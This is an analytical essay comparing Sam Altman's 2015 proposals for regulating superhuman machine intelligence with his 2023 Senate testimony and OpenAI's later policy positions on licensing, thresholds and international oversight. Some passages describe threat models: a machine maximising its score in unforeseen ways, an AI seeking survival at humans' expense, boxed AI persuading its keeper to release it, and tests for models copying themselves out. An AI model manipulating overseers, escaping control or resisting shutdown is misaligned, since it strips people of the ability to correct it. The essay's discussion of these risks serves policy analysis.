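# Sam Altman's 2015 proposals for regulating machine intelligence and OpenAI's later policy positions

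## Who was Sam Altman in 2015, and what kinds of AI rules are being compared?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he published a two-part essay on his personal blog about what he called superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), a machine more capable than humans. In Part 1, he explained why he feared such a machine. In Part 2, he listed measures he thought governments should take while people were still trying to build it.

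Since 2023, Altman and OpenAI have taken positions on actual laws. Altman testified before the US Senate. OpenAI lobbied the European Union over its AI Act, opposed a California safety bill called SB 1047, and asked in 2025 for federal law to override state AI laws. Since June 2026, it has asked for binding federal rules. Some of these positions seem to reverse the 2015 essay, while others seem to restate its proposals in legal language. Telling which is which requires knowing what Altman was doing when he wrote the essay and what each kind of rule would require developers to do.

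### Altman before OpenAI

In February 2015 Altman was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that gives young start-ups money and advice in return for shares. He had been a founder in the first batch it funded, in 2005. In *Sam Altman for President*, the firm's co-founder Paul Graham (2014) described spending more than a year recruiting him for the job. *Meet Y Combinator's Bold Whiz Kid Boss*, a magazine profile by Ankeny from about a year into his tenure, introduced him as the man behind the social networking app Loopt. He was an investor whose first-hand knowledge of AI went back to his student days in Stanford's AI lab. VentureBeat opened its report on part 2 by noting that Altman usually thought technology had too much regulation.

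The dates come from a lawsuit. Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, the filing with which Elon Musk sued Altman and OpenAI, put part 1 on 25 February 2015 and part 2 in early March. A complaint is one litigant's account, but these dates fit VentureBeat's report, which appeared on the day of part 2 and placed part 1 in the previous week. (Altman had promised the sequel for the next day.)

One commenter on *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong repost of both parts, trusted the essay as an honest record of Altman's views because he had no financial or reputational stake in the technology yet. That was about right in February, but not for much longer. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of emails that came out in the Musk litigation, includes one that Altman sent Musk on 25 May, exactly three months after part 1. In it, Altman saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from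 developing AI, thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first, and asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He added that the project would of course "aggressively support all regulation".

By early June 2015, Altman had told a conference audience that AI would most likely end the world but would produce great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) reports this remark, as well as his saying that he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research if he were Barack Obama and that he had just invested in a company doing such work.

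According to Musk, Altman approached him in March about an open letter to the US government on AI, and the two began to draft it. On 24 June Altman proposed waiting until the lab was under way, then releasing the letter with a message about the constraints the world needs. He suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. The delay may have been tactical, but it is also an early case of Altman putting building AI ahead of campaigning to regulate it, within four months of the essay.

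OpenAI became a Delaware corporation on 8 December 2015. Three days later, OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit research company with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. Fortune (2015) reported that Altman was among the donors. The announcement acknowledged that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly" and proposed a well-meaning research institution as the remedy. It did not mention government regulation.

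### The argument of part 1

In *Machine intelligence, part 1* Altman called superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate. But he thought a virus would probably leave survivors, while SMI might leave none. He also wrote that people already feared the other big threats, but most did not fear SMI.

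Altman explained how a machine might kill everyone without malice, while pursuing some other goal. Most machine intelligence work involves a "fitness function", a score that the program tries to raise. Altman said he had learnt at Stanford that programs often raise it in ways their programmers never foresaw. For most goals, a very capable program could use resources that humans are using. Survival would also help it achieve many goals, and it might survive more easily with no humans around. Altman compared this to hand-washing, since people bear no grudge against the bacteria on their hands and simply want them out of the way. He recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

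This argument is a sketch. It makes it plausible that a machine with a badly chosen goal and enough power would be lethal, but it does not establish how likely developers are to choose such a goal, or whether the machine could gather that much power before anyone noticed. Altman guessed that someone, at some point, would probably tell a program to survive and reproduce. Still, if the danger can come from an accident during development, laws that punish people for misusing finished products will not address it, and a regulator has to look at what developers are doing beforehand.

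Altman wasn't sure that humanity could survive SMI. One of his favourite explanations for the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of alien life) was that biological intelligence always ends up building machines that destroy it. Still, he wrote, "I feel we should fight it."

Altman found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether machine intelligence was ten years away or a hundred. He thought programs and computing power were both improving exponentially, and that software able to improve itself would speed this up, so progress might look slow for years and then suddenly become very fast. Human intelligence might turn out to be a few algorithms running on a lot of computing power, in which case the field could be one algorithm away. He also suspected that people redefined intelligence whenever a machine achieved some of it, as they had with chess and *Jeopardy!*, and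 so overlooked the progress. But he admitted that forty years of research had brought little advance on learning or creativity, the parts that seemed hard.

Altman ended part 1 by criticizing people who agree that SMI would be dangerous but think it impossible or very distant. He called this "sloppy, dangerous thinking". He made the same criticism in another post on the blog, *Technology predictions*, which listed famous failed forecasts about flight, X-rays and atomic power. The last entry was from "many otherwise smart people" in 2015, who found the idea of SMI ridiculous on its face. Altman himself wrote in part 2 that SMI was "probably still decades away", but he objected to treating a long wait as a reason to do nothing.

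### The regulatory tools

A licence is government permission that a company must have to develop or release a model, and that the government can withdraw. Registration only requires the company to notify the government of a model, or of its own existence as a developer, without needing anyone's consent. Pre-release evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities before the public can use it. In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether a developer meets stated safety requirements, as an outside accountant checks a company's books. Incident reporting is a duty to tell a public authority about serious safety failures.

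A threshold is the level of capability, computing power or cost above which a rule applies. For example, truck drivers need a special licence to drive vehicles above a certain weight. In US law, federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Federal rules set the content of the nutrition panel on a cereal box, for instance, and no state may require a different one.

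These tools differ greatly in force. Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron and wants to release it on Monday.

| Rule in force | Who must hear about Heron | Who tests Heron | Who can stop Monday's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because Heron is below the threshold | Nobody | The company, if it wants to | The company |
| Registration | The government | Nobody has to | The company |
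| Incident reporting | A public authority, after a serious failure | Nobody has to | The company |
| Pre-release evaluation | Whoever the rule names, possibly nobody outside | The company, a government institute or a contractor | The company, unless the rule bars release after a failed test |
| Independent audit | The auditor and whoever receives the report | Perhaps nobody: the auditor checks the company's compliance | The company, unless the rule makes a clean audit a condition of release |
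| Licence to release | The government, beforehand | The government, or the company to the government's standard | The government |

Preemption has no row because its effect depends on what replaces the state law. Suppose Heron's home state requires an audit and Congress overrides that requirement. If the federal law requires a licence instead, the company faces stricter rules than before. If it requires only registration, the rules are looser, and if it requires nothing, the company can release Heron on Monday without outside review. A call for preemption therefore can't be counted as a call for more or less regulation until its author says what the federal rule should contain.

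Only the licence, by its nature, lets someone outside the company refuse permission. The kind of licence determines when the government can refuse. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper on the most capable general-purpose models, separates a licence to develop a model from a licence to deploy it widely. A development licence could have stopped Heron before training began. Under a deployment licence, the company could train what it liked, but would have to show that it met a set of safety standards before a wide release, and keep meeting them to keep the licence. The paper cites air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries that already work this way. It reserves licensing for the highest-risk AI activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate.

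It also matters whether a rule can be enforced. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) proposes that the leading labs agree on shared safety principles, and compares this to how society developed building codes and fire standards. The comparison makes these principles sound more binding than they would be, because a building inspector can keep tenants out of an unsafe building, while a standard agreed only among labs would leave the decision about Heron with the company.

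### What would count as a change of position

The comparison is uneven because Altman wrote the 2015 essay as a private person, about a machine nobody had built, while OpenAI's later letters and filings deal with particular bills and with products the company sells. Altman expected critics to find his proposals far too vague, said they would be right, and described part 2 of the essay as the start of a conversation. Approving of safeguards in a blog post is easy, and a company can sincerely want a safeguard but still object to the clause that would impose it.

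A fair test of a reversal is whether someone supported a measure and later opposed the same measure for the same kind of system. If Altman asked for licences above some level of capability and later opposed licences above that level, he changed his position. If OpenAI opposed them, the company departed from what its chief executive had said. That is worth recording, but it is his own reversal only if he signed the document or made the statement himself. Opposing an audit of much weaker models doesn't meet the test, and neither does wanting the federal government to enforce a rule instead of a state. Silence doesn't meet it either, or OpenAI's launch announcement, which didn't mention regulation, would already count. Someone who once wanted licences and later asks for registration has retreated, but he has reversed his position only if he also rejects licences.

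Most disputes will be about whether two proposals cover "the same kind of system". OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman signed with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed different treatment for AI efforts above and below a high threshold. Above it, they expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Below it, they wanted companies and open-source projects to be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". OpenAI made much the same division in November 2025. It said that most developers, and almost all uses of AI at around its present level, should face minimal new burdens and no "50-state patchwork" of rules, while superintelligence would probably require working closely with several countries' governments.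 Under this division, OpenAI can oppose many bills about existing products without contradicting the 2015 essay.

The defence has a weakness, though. It depends heavily on who draws the line, and a company can keep describing each new model as ordinary technology. In the same November 2025 post, OpenAI judged that systems able to solve the hardest problems of the day were closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher, but it still wanted light rules for almost all uses of the technology.

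Altman's 2015 essay proposed that regulators observe companies *working on* superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), so oversight would begin before SMI existed. A company that says it is trying to build superintelligence fits that description, however modest its current product. If a bill asks frontier developers to show a regulator what their models can do, OpenAI therefore can't use the essay to object that superintelligence is still some way off. It can use the essay to make that objection to a bill governing software that sorts job applications.

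## What did Altman propose in 2015?

*Machine intelligence, part 2*, an essay of little more than a thousand words, calls on the US government "and all other governments" to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), and lists five things the regulation should do. Altman complained that people had lately talked a lot about the dangers of machine intelligence but very little about how to reduce them. He gave three reasons for this. Some people were almost proud of believing that the algorithms in their neurons would never be reproduced in silicon. Working out what to do was also very hard, and seemed less possible the more one thought about it. Finally, SMI was probably decades away, and people had more urgent problems.

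Altman wanted the rules to address two dangers. The first was deliberate misuse, such as someone using machine intelligence to wreak havoc on financial markets or air traffic control. The second was what he called the "accident" case, in which a developer builds SMI and it acts unpredictably. He expected the first serious trouble to come from people and SMI working together, but most of the detail in his list concerns accidents.

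### The five measures

The first measure was a framework for observing progress. Altman wanted someone to look around the world for groups that seemed to be training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Looking for signs of help is clever because a group can hide its computers more easily than a series of results its staff could not have produced alone. But he did not say who would search for these groups or what they should do when they found one.

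He also wanted regulators to observe companies working on SMI. The companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, but would not have to disclose how they did it. He added that governments would probably out-resource any private company once they got serious about SMI. Regulators could learn from these demonstrations how far a company had got, but much less about whether its system was safe. Altman had warned in Part 1 about programs that raise their scores in ways their programmers never foresaw, and an official watching a demonstration would see the result but not how the system achieved it.

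The second measure was a set of compulsory safeguards during development. Altman suggested that beyond "a certain checkpoint", the law could require developers to work only on airgapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. It could also require a person to intervene before each new iteration of self-improving software, and outside reviewers to check certain parts of the code. These are the most concrete rules in the post, though he offered them only as examples. He said that implementing them, if possible at all, would take a huge amount of technical research, almost entirely separate from the work then under way to make machines more capable. He wanted that research to start immediately.

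Altman never said where the checkpoint should be. The closest he came to giving a measure was in a footnote about guessing when SMI might arrive. He told readers to assume that a brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) and that the average neuron fires five times a second, and then to work out when a computer could simulate all that. Those figures give 500 trillion synaptic events a second. If a computer needed one arithmetic operation per event, the fastest supercomputer of 2015, at more than 30 quadrillion operations a second, was already about sixty times faster than necessary. If it needed a thousand operations per event, the same machine was about fifteen times too slow. A legislator could not have drawn a threshold from so wide a range, and Altman did not suggest doing so. He also thought progress in algorithms mattered, which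 would be even harder to define in a statute.

Altman thought the safeguards were worth trying, but he was not optimistic that they would work "for anything except accidental errors", because humans would always be the weak link. He pointed to the AI-in-a-box thought experiments, in which a sealed-off machine that can only talk to its human keeper persuades the keeper to let it out. An airgap might contain a program that copies itself somewhere by mistake, and a code reviewer might catch a bug. But the machine Altman feared in part 1 was a very capable one pursuing the wrong goal, and it could manipulate its keepers. He had no solution for that, or for a keeper who wanted to misuse the machine.

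Altman's third measure applied to the machine itself rather than its developers. The law would require the first SMI to have three operating rules: it could not directly or indirectly harm humanity, it should detect other SMI under development but take no action against it, and it should otherwise have no effect on the world. Altman based the rule against harm on the "zeroth law" of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, under which a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. He kept only the first half of that law. The second half would have conflicted with his detection rule, because a machine that detected a dangerous SMI but could not act against it would be letting humanity come to harm through inaction.

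These rules are the most drastic part of the post. A company that spent a fortune building the first SMI could not sell its services or use it to cure diseases. The SMI could only detect rivals, and on a strict reading it could not tell anyone about them, since that would be an action. Altman presumably meant to allow it to tell someone. He also gave no rules for the second SMI, or for what people should do once the first had found it. He admitted that nobody knew how to implement any of this, and again called for research.

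The fourth measure was "lots of funding" for research and development by groups that complied with the rules, especially those working on safety. Altman gave no figure in the post. That June he had floated $100 billion, which Galef noted was about 10,000 times the size of the grant programme run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The figure was not a costed plan, but it suggests how large a public effort he could imagine.

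Altman's last proposal was a longer-term framework for living safely and happily alongside SMI. The most optimistic version he could think of was some kind of merger between humans and machines. He said nobody had to figure this out today and did not elaborate.

### The new agency, and what Altman left out

Altman thought the job would need a new agency because the US had "broken all trust with the tech community" over the previous couple of years. He was probably referring to the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had exposed in 2013. Dataconomy, in *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), took the complaint to be about US intelligence and the government in general. Altman did not argue that existing agencies lacked expertise. It isn't obvious that a new agency of the same government would regain the tech community's trust.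 He gave no details of the agency's powers, staff or budget.

Altman did not propose licensing in 2015. Nobody would have needed permission to start training a system, continue past the checkpoint or release the result. Officials who disliked what a company had demonstrated would have had no stated power to stop it. A company that could not meet the safeguards, such as an airgap, would have been breaking the law, but the government would not have decided whether its project should go ahead. Altman first publicly asked Congress for licences in 2023.

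Altman proposed that companies show their capabilities to regulators, but his post included no provision for public disclosure. The one legal precedent he cited was for secrecy. He noted in a parenthesis that governments had classified privately developed knowledge when it carried a mass risk to human life, and he gave the example of SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium that an Australian company developed. He didn't propose classifying AI research, but a government with the power to classify private research could forbid a company to share its own work, which is a much heavier intervention than an occasional demonstration to regulators.

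Altman's post does not include a liability rule, which would set out who pays when a system does damage. Such a rule would hardly matter after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, but it matters a good deal for Altman's own examples of misuse. If someone used a company's system to disrupt air traffic control, the airlines and passengers would want to know whether they could recover their losses from the company, and a company that expected to pay might take more care beforehand. Altman also did not mention penalties for breaking the rules, a treaty or an international inspectorate. Under his proposal, every government would enact similar regulations of its own.

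### The case for regulating

Altman hoped that regulation would, "in an ideal world", slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", because so much would depend on the first SMI. But rules mostly slow down people who obey them. An airgap requirement would delay and inconvenience a law-abiding lab, while a secret lab could ignore it. Two of his measures could have the opposite effect. The worldwide search might slow hidden groups down if somebody acted on what it found, and the research money might speed compliant groups up if it were worth more to them than the delay. So the hope isn't absurd, but it depends on a response to discovery that he never described and a subsidy whose size he had not specified.

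Helping well-meaning developers finish first also fits badly with part 1, where Altman thought the machine most likely to kill people was one indifferent to them. Well-meaning developers can build such a machine by mistake, so helping them makes everyone safer only if their safeguards work. Altman expected the safeguards to catch little more than simple errors.

Altman wanted the rules to protect people while causing "minimal drag on innovation", though he accepted that some burden was unavoidable. That seems achievable for outside review of a few parts of the code, but the two aims nearly contradict each other for self-improving software. Altman feared that such software would suddenly improve too fast for anyone to control, and requiring a person to intervene at every iteration is meant to hold it to human speed. A reviewer who took a week over each step would slow development enormously,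 while one who approved each step in a minute would add little delay but protect nobody. Altman did not say which aim he would choose when they conflicted, and most of the debate over actual AI bills is about that choice.

His account of enforcement is better. He expected most venture firms and large technology companies not to want to break major laws, so developers who needed their money would comply. He worked in this business himself. This also fits his forecast of who would build SMI. He thought a lone wolf in a garage was possible, but a group of very smart people with a lot of resources was more likely. A group that needs a lot of money has to raise it, usually from funders who take legal advice.

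Relying on investors to enforce the rules has gaps, however. Investors fear a law when breaking it is expensive, but Altman proposed no penalties. Governments, which he expected to have more resources than companies, don't raise venture capital for their own laboratories. OpenAI, which he co-founded that December, started as a non-profit funded by pledges, so its donors would have had to enforce the rules. They would probably also have disliked breaking major laws, but they had no investment to lose.

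Some people worried that regulation would slow American progress and ensure that someone else developed SMI first. Altman replied that "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to overcome US companies' huge head start and density of talent. He also thought the first SMI would probably involve US companies in some way and so be subject to American law.

This argument was reasonable for early 2015, though Altman offered no evidence for the size of the lead. It depends on the regulation being light and the lead being long. Requiring an airgap and a human check on every iteration may not be light regulation. Altman had also written in part 1 that researchers might be one algorithm away from matching human intelligence. If so, a lead in talent and companies could disappear quickly. His call for every government to regulate would solve the problem if they all did so, but he didn't explain how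 to get them to agree.

The reply is also conditional. Altman said that modest rules would not lose the race, not that safety was worth losing it for. Someone with that view could later oppose a bill without contradicting the 2015 post, if they decided that the lead had shrunk or that the bill was too burdensome, but they should explain what had changed.

### How people received it

Seven people read drafts of the two parts, and Altman gave special thanks to one of them, Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who now runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The readers also included Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who had both already written about risks from AI. So some well-informed people could object to the five measures before Altman published them, although his thanks don't show that they agreed.

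The press coverage was friendly and shallow. VentureBeat went through the measures on the day of the post but misreported the first, saying that Altman wanted a system for measuring the *benefit* of using or training machine intelligence, and perhaps standards for disclosing research. It then quoted his statement that companies should not have to disclose how they worked. Dataconomy grouped him with others worried about AI, including Elon Musk and Bill Gates. It reported the observation framework and the rule against harming humanity but left out the development safeguards, the part a legislator could most easily have used.

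The "bandwagon" in Dataconomy's headline referred to worrying about AI. Altman had complained that few of the people worrying had said what governments should do. Neither outlet asked whether his measures would work or quoted anyone who thought they would not.

### The other plan

Altman had sketched a rather different strategy in February 2015, shortly before part 1, in an essay called *The Software Revolution*. The essay was mainly about work and wealth. He expected software to create wealth and destroy jobs, and thought extreme inequality would probably be one of the biggest social problems of the next twenty years. He also feared that AI and synthetic biology could give small groups or even individuals the power to do great harm. He recommended trying to legislate sensible safeguards, but working very hard to make sure technology gave the good side a larger edge than the bad side. He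 suggested that if people could make a bad AI, maybe they could also make a good AI to stop it.

The idea of a good AI that stops a bad one is hard to reconcile with part 2, where the first SMI may detect others but may not act against them. The idea gives a well-meaning person a reason to build an SMI, but the operating rules in part 2 would prohibit most of the uses he might build it for. Altman didn't mention the conflict. He pursued both regulation and building for the rest of 2015, and the records from Musk's lawsuit show what happened to both plans in private.

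KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial of Musk's lawsuit reported that a federal jury sided with Altman and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk's account of events therefore calls for caution. The emails are stronger evidence because they record what the two men wrote at the time.

In the complaint, Musk said that he and Altman began approaching influential people in technology and AI about signing their open letter to the US government soon after Altman suggested it in March. According to Musk, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, told him in April that he had heard from several sources about a letter asking the President to regulate AI. Musk defended the idea, arguing that good regulation might well speed up AI in the long run, because without it an AI could do great harm and the public might then demand a ban on the research.

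This is a better argument for the industry to accept regulation than anything in part 2. Altman had treated rules as a burden to minimize, while Musk treated them as protection for the whole field. Musk also alleged that five days later Hassabis announced the first meeting of an AI ethics board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind, and that the board turned out to be a façade meant to slow regulation. This is Musk's interpretation of a competitor's motives, and the timing alone can't establish it.

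On 25 May, Altman promised Musk that the lab would "aggressively support all regulation." He wrote this to win over Musk, who wanted AI regulated, and it required nothing of him at the time because no such regulation existed. The wording is broader than anything in part 2. Taken literally, it commits the lab to backing any AI rule, however clumsy. Few people would hold Altman to that, and it seems fairer to read the promise as a statement of attitude, which clearly put the lab on the regulators' side.

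*A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*, published by The Decoder, reproduces Altman's more detailed proposal of 24 June from the court exhibit. The first of its five numbered points is the lab's mission, to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". The fifth is the delayed regulation letter, and Altman was happy to leave Musk's name off it. Musk replied that he agreed on everything.

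Less than four months earlier, Altman had wanted the law to stop the first SMI from affecting the world in almost any way. The June mission doesn't strictly contradict the operating rules, because a general AI need not be superhuman, but it does show that, of his two plans, he had chosen to build.

It is unclear what happened to the letter. Musk said in the complaint that it came out on 28 October 2015 with more than eleven thousand signatures, including Stephen Hawking's, but this is doubtful. Altman had planned to wait for the lab to launch, which it did not do until December. The signatures also sound like those on an open letter about AI research priorities that the Future of Life Institute organised in January 2015, before Altman wrote either part of his essay. Musk's lawyers may have confused the two letters. Musk also said that he met President Obama that year and argued for regulation,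 and that "regulation never came".

Altman also proposed a rule for the lab itself. In an email of 20 November, published in *OpenAI Email Archives*, he told Musk that the bylaws would forbid the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity unless the board consented, and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this. In part 2 he had given nobody the power to refuse a release, but he now proposed giving it to a board of himself, Musk, Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect. In his reply, Musk objected to the lab's ties with Y Combinator and to the way it would pay people, but not to the release rule.

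## What did Altman ask the Senate for in 2023?

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable AI models, whichever company built them. ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous in the previous six months, and the company had released GPT-4, then its most advanced model, in March. In November 2015 Altman had wanted a private board to control what his lab could release.

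The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law also heard from Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology and neuroscience and a well-known critic of current AI. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). In it, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, quotes Altman's 2015 essay, which called superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggests that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asks him what his biggest nightmare is.

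Altman had been thinking of human extinction when he wrote that line, but he answered about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that he doubted jobs were Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, records Altman's reply that he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Altman neither repeated nor withdrew the 2015 claim.

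### The written statement

Altman spoke at the May hearing and wrote a statement for it, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). OpenAI's website dates the statement to 22 June, but that date matches his later answers to senators' questions. Most of the statement describes OpenAI's products and safety work, and his requests to the government come near the end.

Altman wanted AI companies, especially those with the most powerful models, to meet safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release and publication of the results. He said that to ensure this, the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial capability threshold, along with incentives to comply fully.

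Altman suggested licensing "or" registration, so Congress could have considered both, chosen registration, and done everything he asked. Registration would not let Congress stop a release.

Altman also suggested that a broad range of experts and organisations write the safety standards and update them regularly, because the technology was changing quickly. He asked policymakers to consider how to apply licensing around the world and whether an intergovernmental body should oversee AI. He did not ask for a new American agency in the written statement.

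In his opening remarks at the hearing, Altman said the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements. This wording was more tentative than the written version, but the rule he described was stronger because it left out registration.

### What he told the senators

Altman went further under questioning from Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina. Graham said that nobody can just decide to build a nuclear power plant, because a federal commission licenses them, and asked whether the tools Altman was creating should need licences too. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, Altman answered, "Yes. We've been calling for this." Graham then suggested an agency that could issue and revoke licences, and Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have that power.

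Later John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day. In the Hendrix transcript, Altman named three:

1. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", make sure that it met safety standards, and have the power to take the licence away.
2. The safety standards would concentrate on dangerous capabilities, and a model would have to pass specific tests before deployment. One test would look at whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
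3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the stated safety thresholds.

This is much firmer than "should consider", though Altman was answering a question about what he would do with absolute power. He mostly stood by it once he had time to think and lawyers to consult. In his *Questions for the Record* (2023), the follow-up answers of 22 June, he wrote that OpenAI supported developing "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, with "and" where the earlier wording had "or". He gave the same answer, word for word, to Kennedy and to Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee. In it he cited the same four licensed industries as *Frontier AI Regulation*.

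Altman did not mention a new agency or independent audits in the answer, though, and he said many questions about how to design a licensing system were still open. Until new laws took effect, he thought voluntary commitments by companies could be useful on matters such as testing before deployment.

### How the licence would work

Altman never described the whole procedure in one place, but his statements fit together fairly well. Suppose the company that built Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, wants to train a much stronger successor.

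1. The company works out whether the new model will be above the threshold. If it won't be, the company needs no licence.
2. If it will be, the company applies to the agency. The written statement covers both development and release, so the company might need permission before training the model and again before releasing it.
3. The company trains the model under the conditions of its licence. In June, Altman suggested that these could include state-of-the-art security.
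4. Company staff and outside testers check the model for dangerous capabilities.
5. Independent auditors decide whether the results meet the agency's standards.
6. If they do, the company publishes the results and releases the model. The agency can still withdraw the licence later.

The last step works best for companies that keep control of their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as OpenAI did. In his written statement, Altman said OpenAI kept its most powerful models on its own services and shared their weights only with its partner Microsoft. An agency could order such a company to switch a model off, but it could not recall a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded. Regulation of those models would depend entirely on the check before release.

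Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked whether the law should forbid companies to deploy a model capable of some harmful act, or forbid only the act. Altman wanted both. The pre-release tests are therefore central, because a regulator can't enforce a limit on a model's capabilities without a way to find out what they are.

Kennedy asked in writing for a specific list of tests that a model has to pass before deployment. Altman replied by describing how OpenAI made its own decisions. A safety board reviewed models likely to have much greater and more novel capabilities than earlier ones, but not models similar to existing ones. Sometimes OpenAI set a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a risk category. At other times it judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable enough point. Altman also enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's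 account of the dangers it had looked for in that model and what it had found.

This is a reasonable answer if Kennedy was asking what OpenAI did at the time, but it does not provide tests for a licence. An agency that refused permission because its staff felt their understanding had not converged would struggle to defend the refusal in court. Altman said that OpenAI and other labs were still developing standardized tests for dangerous capabilities, so he may not have had a better list to give. If so, the licence he had proposed in May depended on tests that did not yet exist.

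### Where the threshold would fall

Ossoff also asked Altman to try defining what the law would cover. Altman said the easiest method would be to require a licence for models built with more than a certain amount of computing power, though that amount would have to change as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate.

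Each method has an advantage he didn't discuss. A company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before it starts training, so a computing threshold can trigger a development licence. The company may not know what the model can do until after training, when it is too late to require that licence. Congress could have required companies to apply for a licence if they planned to use more than a set amount of computing power, then used capability tests to decide whether they could release their models.

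Ossoff pressed him for examples of capabilities. Altman offered to follow up with the senator's office, then suggested two when Ossoff insisted: persuading or manipulating people to change what they do or believe, and helping to create novel biological agents.

The persuasion example would set the threshold very low, and GPT-4 might already have needed a licence. Earlier that morning, Altman had told Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, that models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. But he had also told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that the licensing scheme was not meant for models' abilities at the time. He wanted it for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, and he wasn't sure how long that would take.

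His statements over those five weeks put the line in several places.

| Occasion | What would need a licence or similar control | Would GPT-4 need one? |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to Graham, 16 May | The tools OpenAI was creating | Yes, on a plain reading |
| Reply to Hirono, 16 May | Systems approaching AGI | No |
| Reply to Ossoff, 16 May | Models that can manipulate people or help create novel biological agents | Possibly |
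| *Governance of superintelligence*, 22 May | Efforts to build systems more powerful than any existing technology | No |
| Written answers, 22 June | Future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe | No, but its successor probably would |

Altman gave a quick yes to Graham's leading question, and he gave Ossoff examples that he described as off the cuff. Apart from those answers, he was fairly consistent that GPT-4 should be exempt. He was much less clear about whether the next model should be, which mattered more to a company planning its next few years.

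The June version is the most practical, because a regulator could apply it without predicting when AGI will arrive. The threshold would rise each time developers showed a stronger model to be safe. But someone has to judge whether they have shown this, and if the developers do it themselves, they set their own threshold. Altman acknowledged in June that the definition of the covered models was still open. The June version is more developed than his 2015 "checkpoint", but it isn't yet precise enough for a legislator to put in a bill.

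### The international authority

At the hearing, Altman told Durbin that effective regulation would eventually have to be global. He admitted this sounded naive, but pointed out that governments had done it before with the International Atomic Energy Agency. He thought the United States could lead because of its power over AI companies and their chip supply.

Six days later he and two co-founders called for a similar international agency in *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They suggested that companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the rules the agency might one day impose, and that individual countries could then make those rules law. Tracking computing power and energy use would help inspectors find the relevant projects.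 The agency would deal only with threats to human survival and leave each country to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

The founders also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. One option was for major governments to set up a joint project that would include many existing efforts. Another was a collective agreement, backed by the new agency, to limit how much the most advanced AI could improve each year.

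The founders' second option, a yearly limit on AI progress, is surprising after what Altman had told Hawley. In March, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In the Hendrix transcript, which runs part of his reply into Hawley's question, Altman rejected a fixed-length pause. He said audits and safety standards mattered more, and asked what anyone would do when the six months were up. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. The two positions are compatible, since a lasting limit would avoid the problem of what to do when a pause ended. But it would need far more enforcement. The founders warned that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and a yearly limit would also require monitoring every serious developer.

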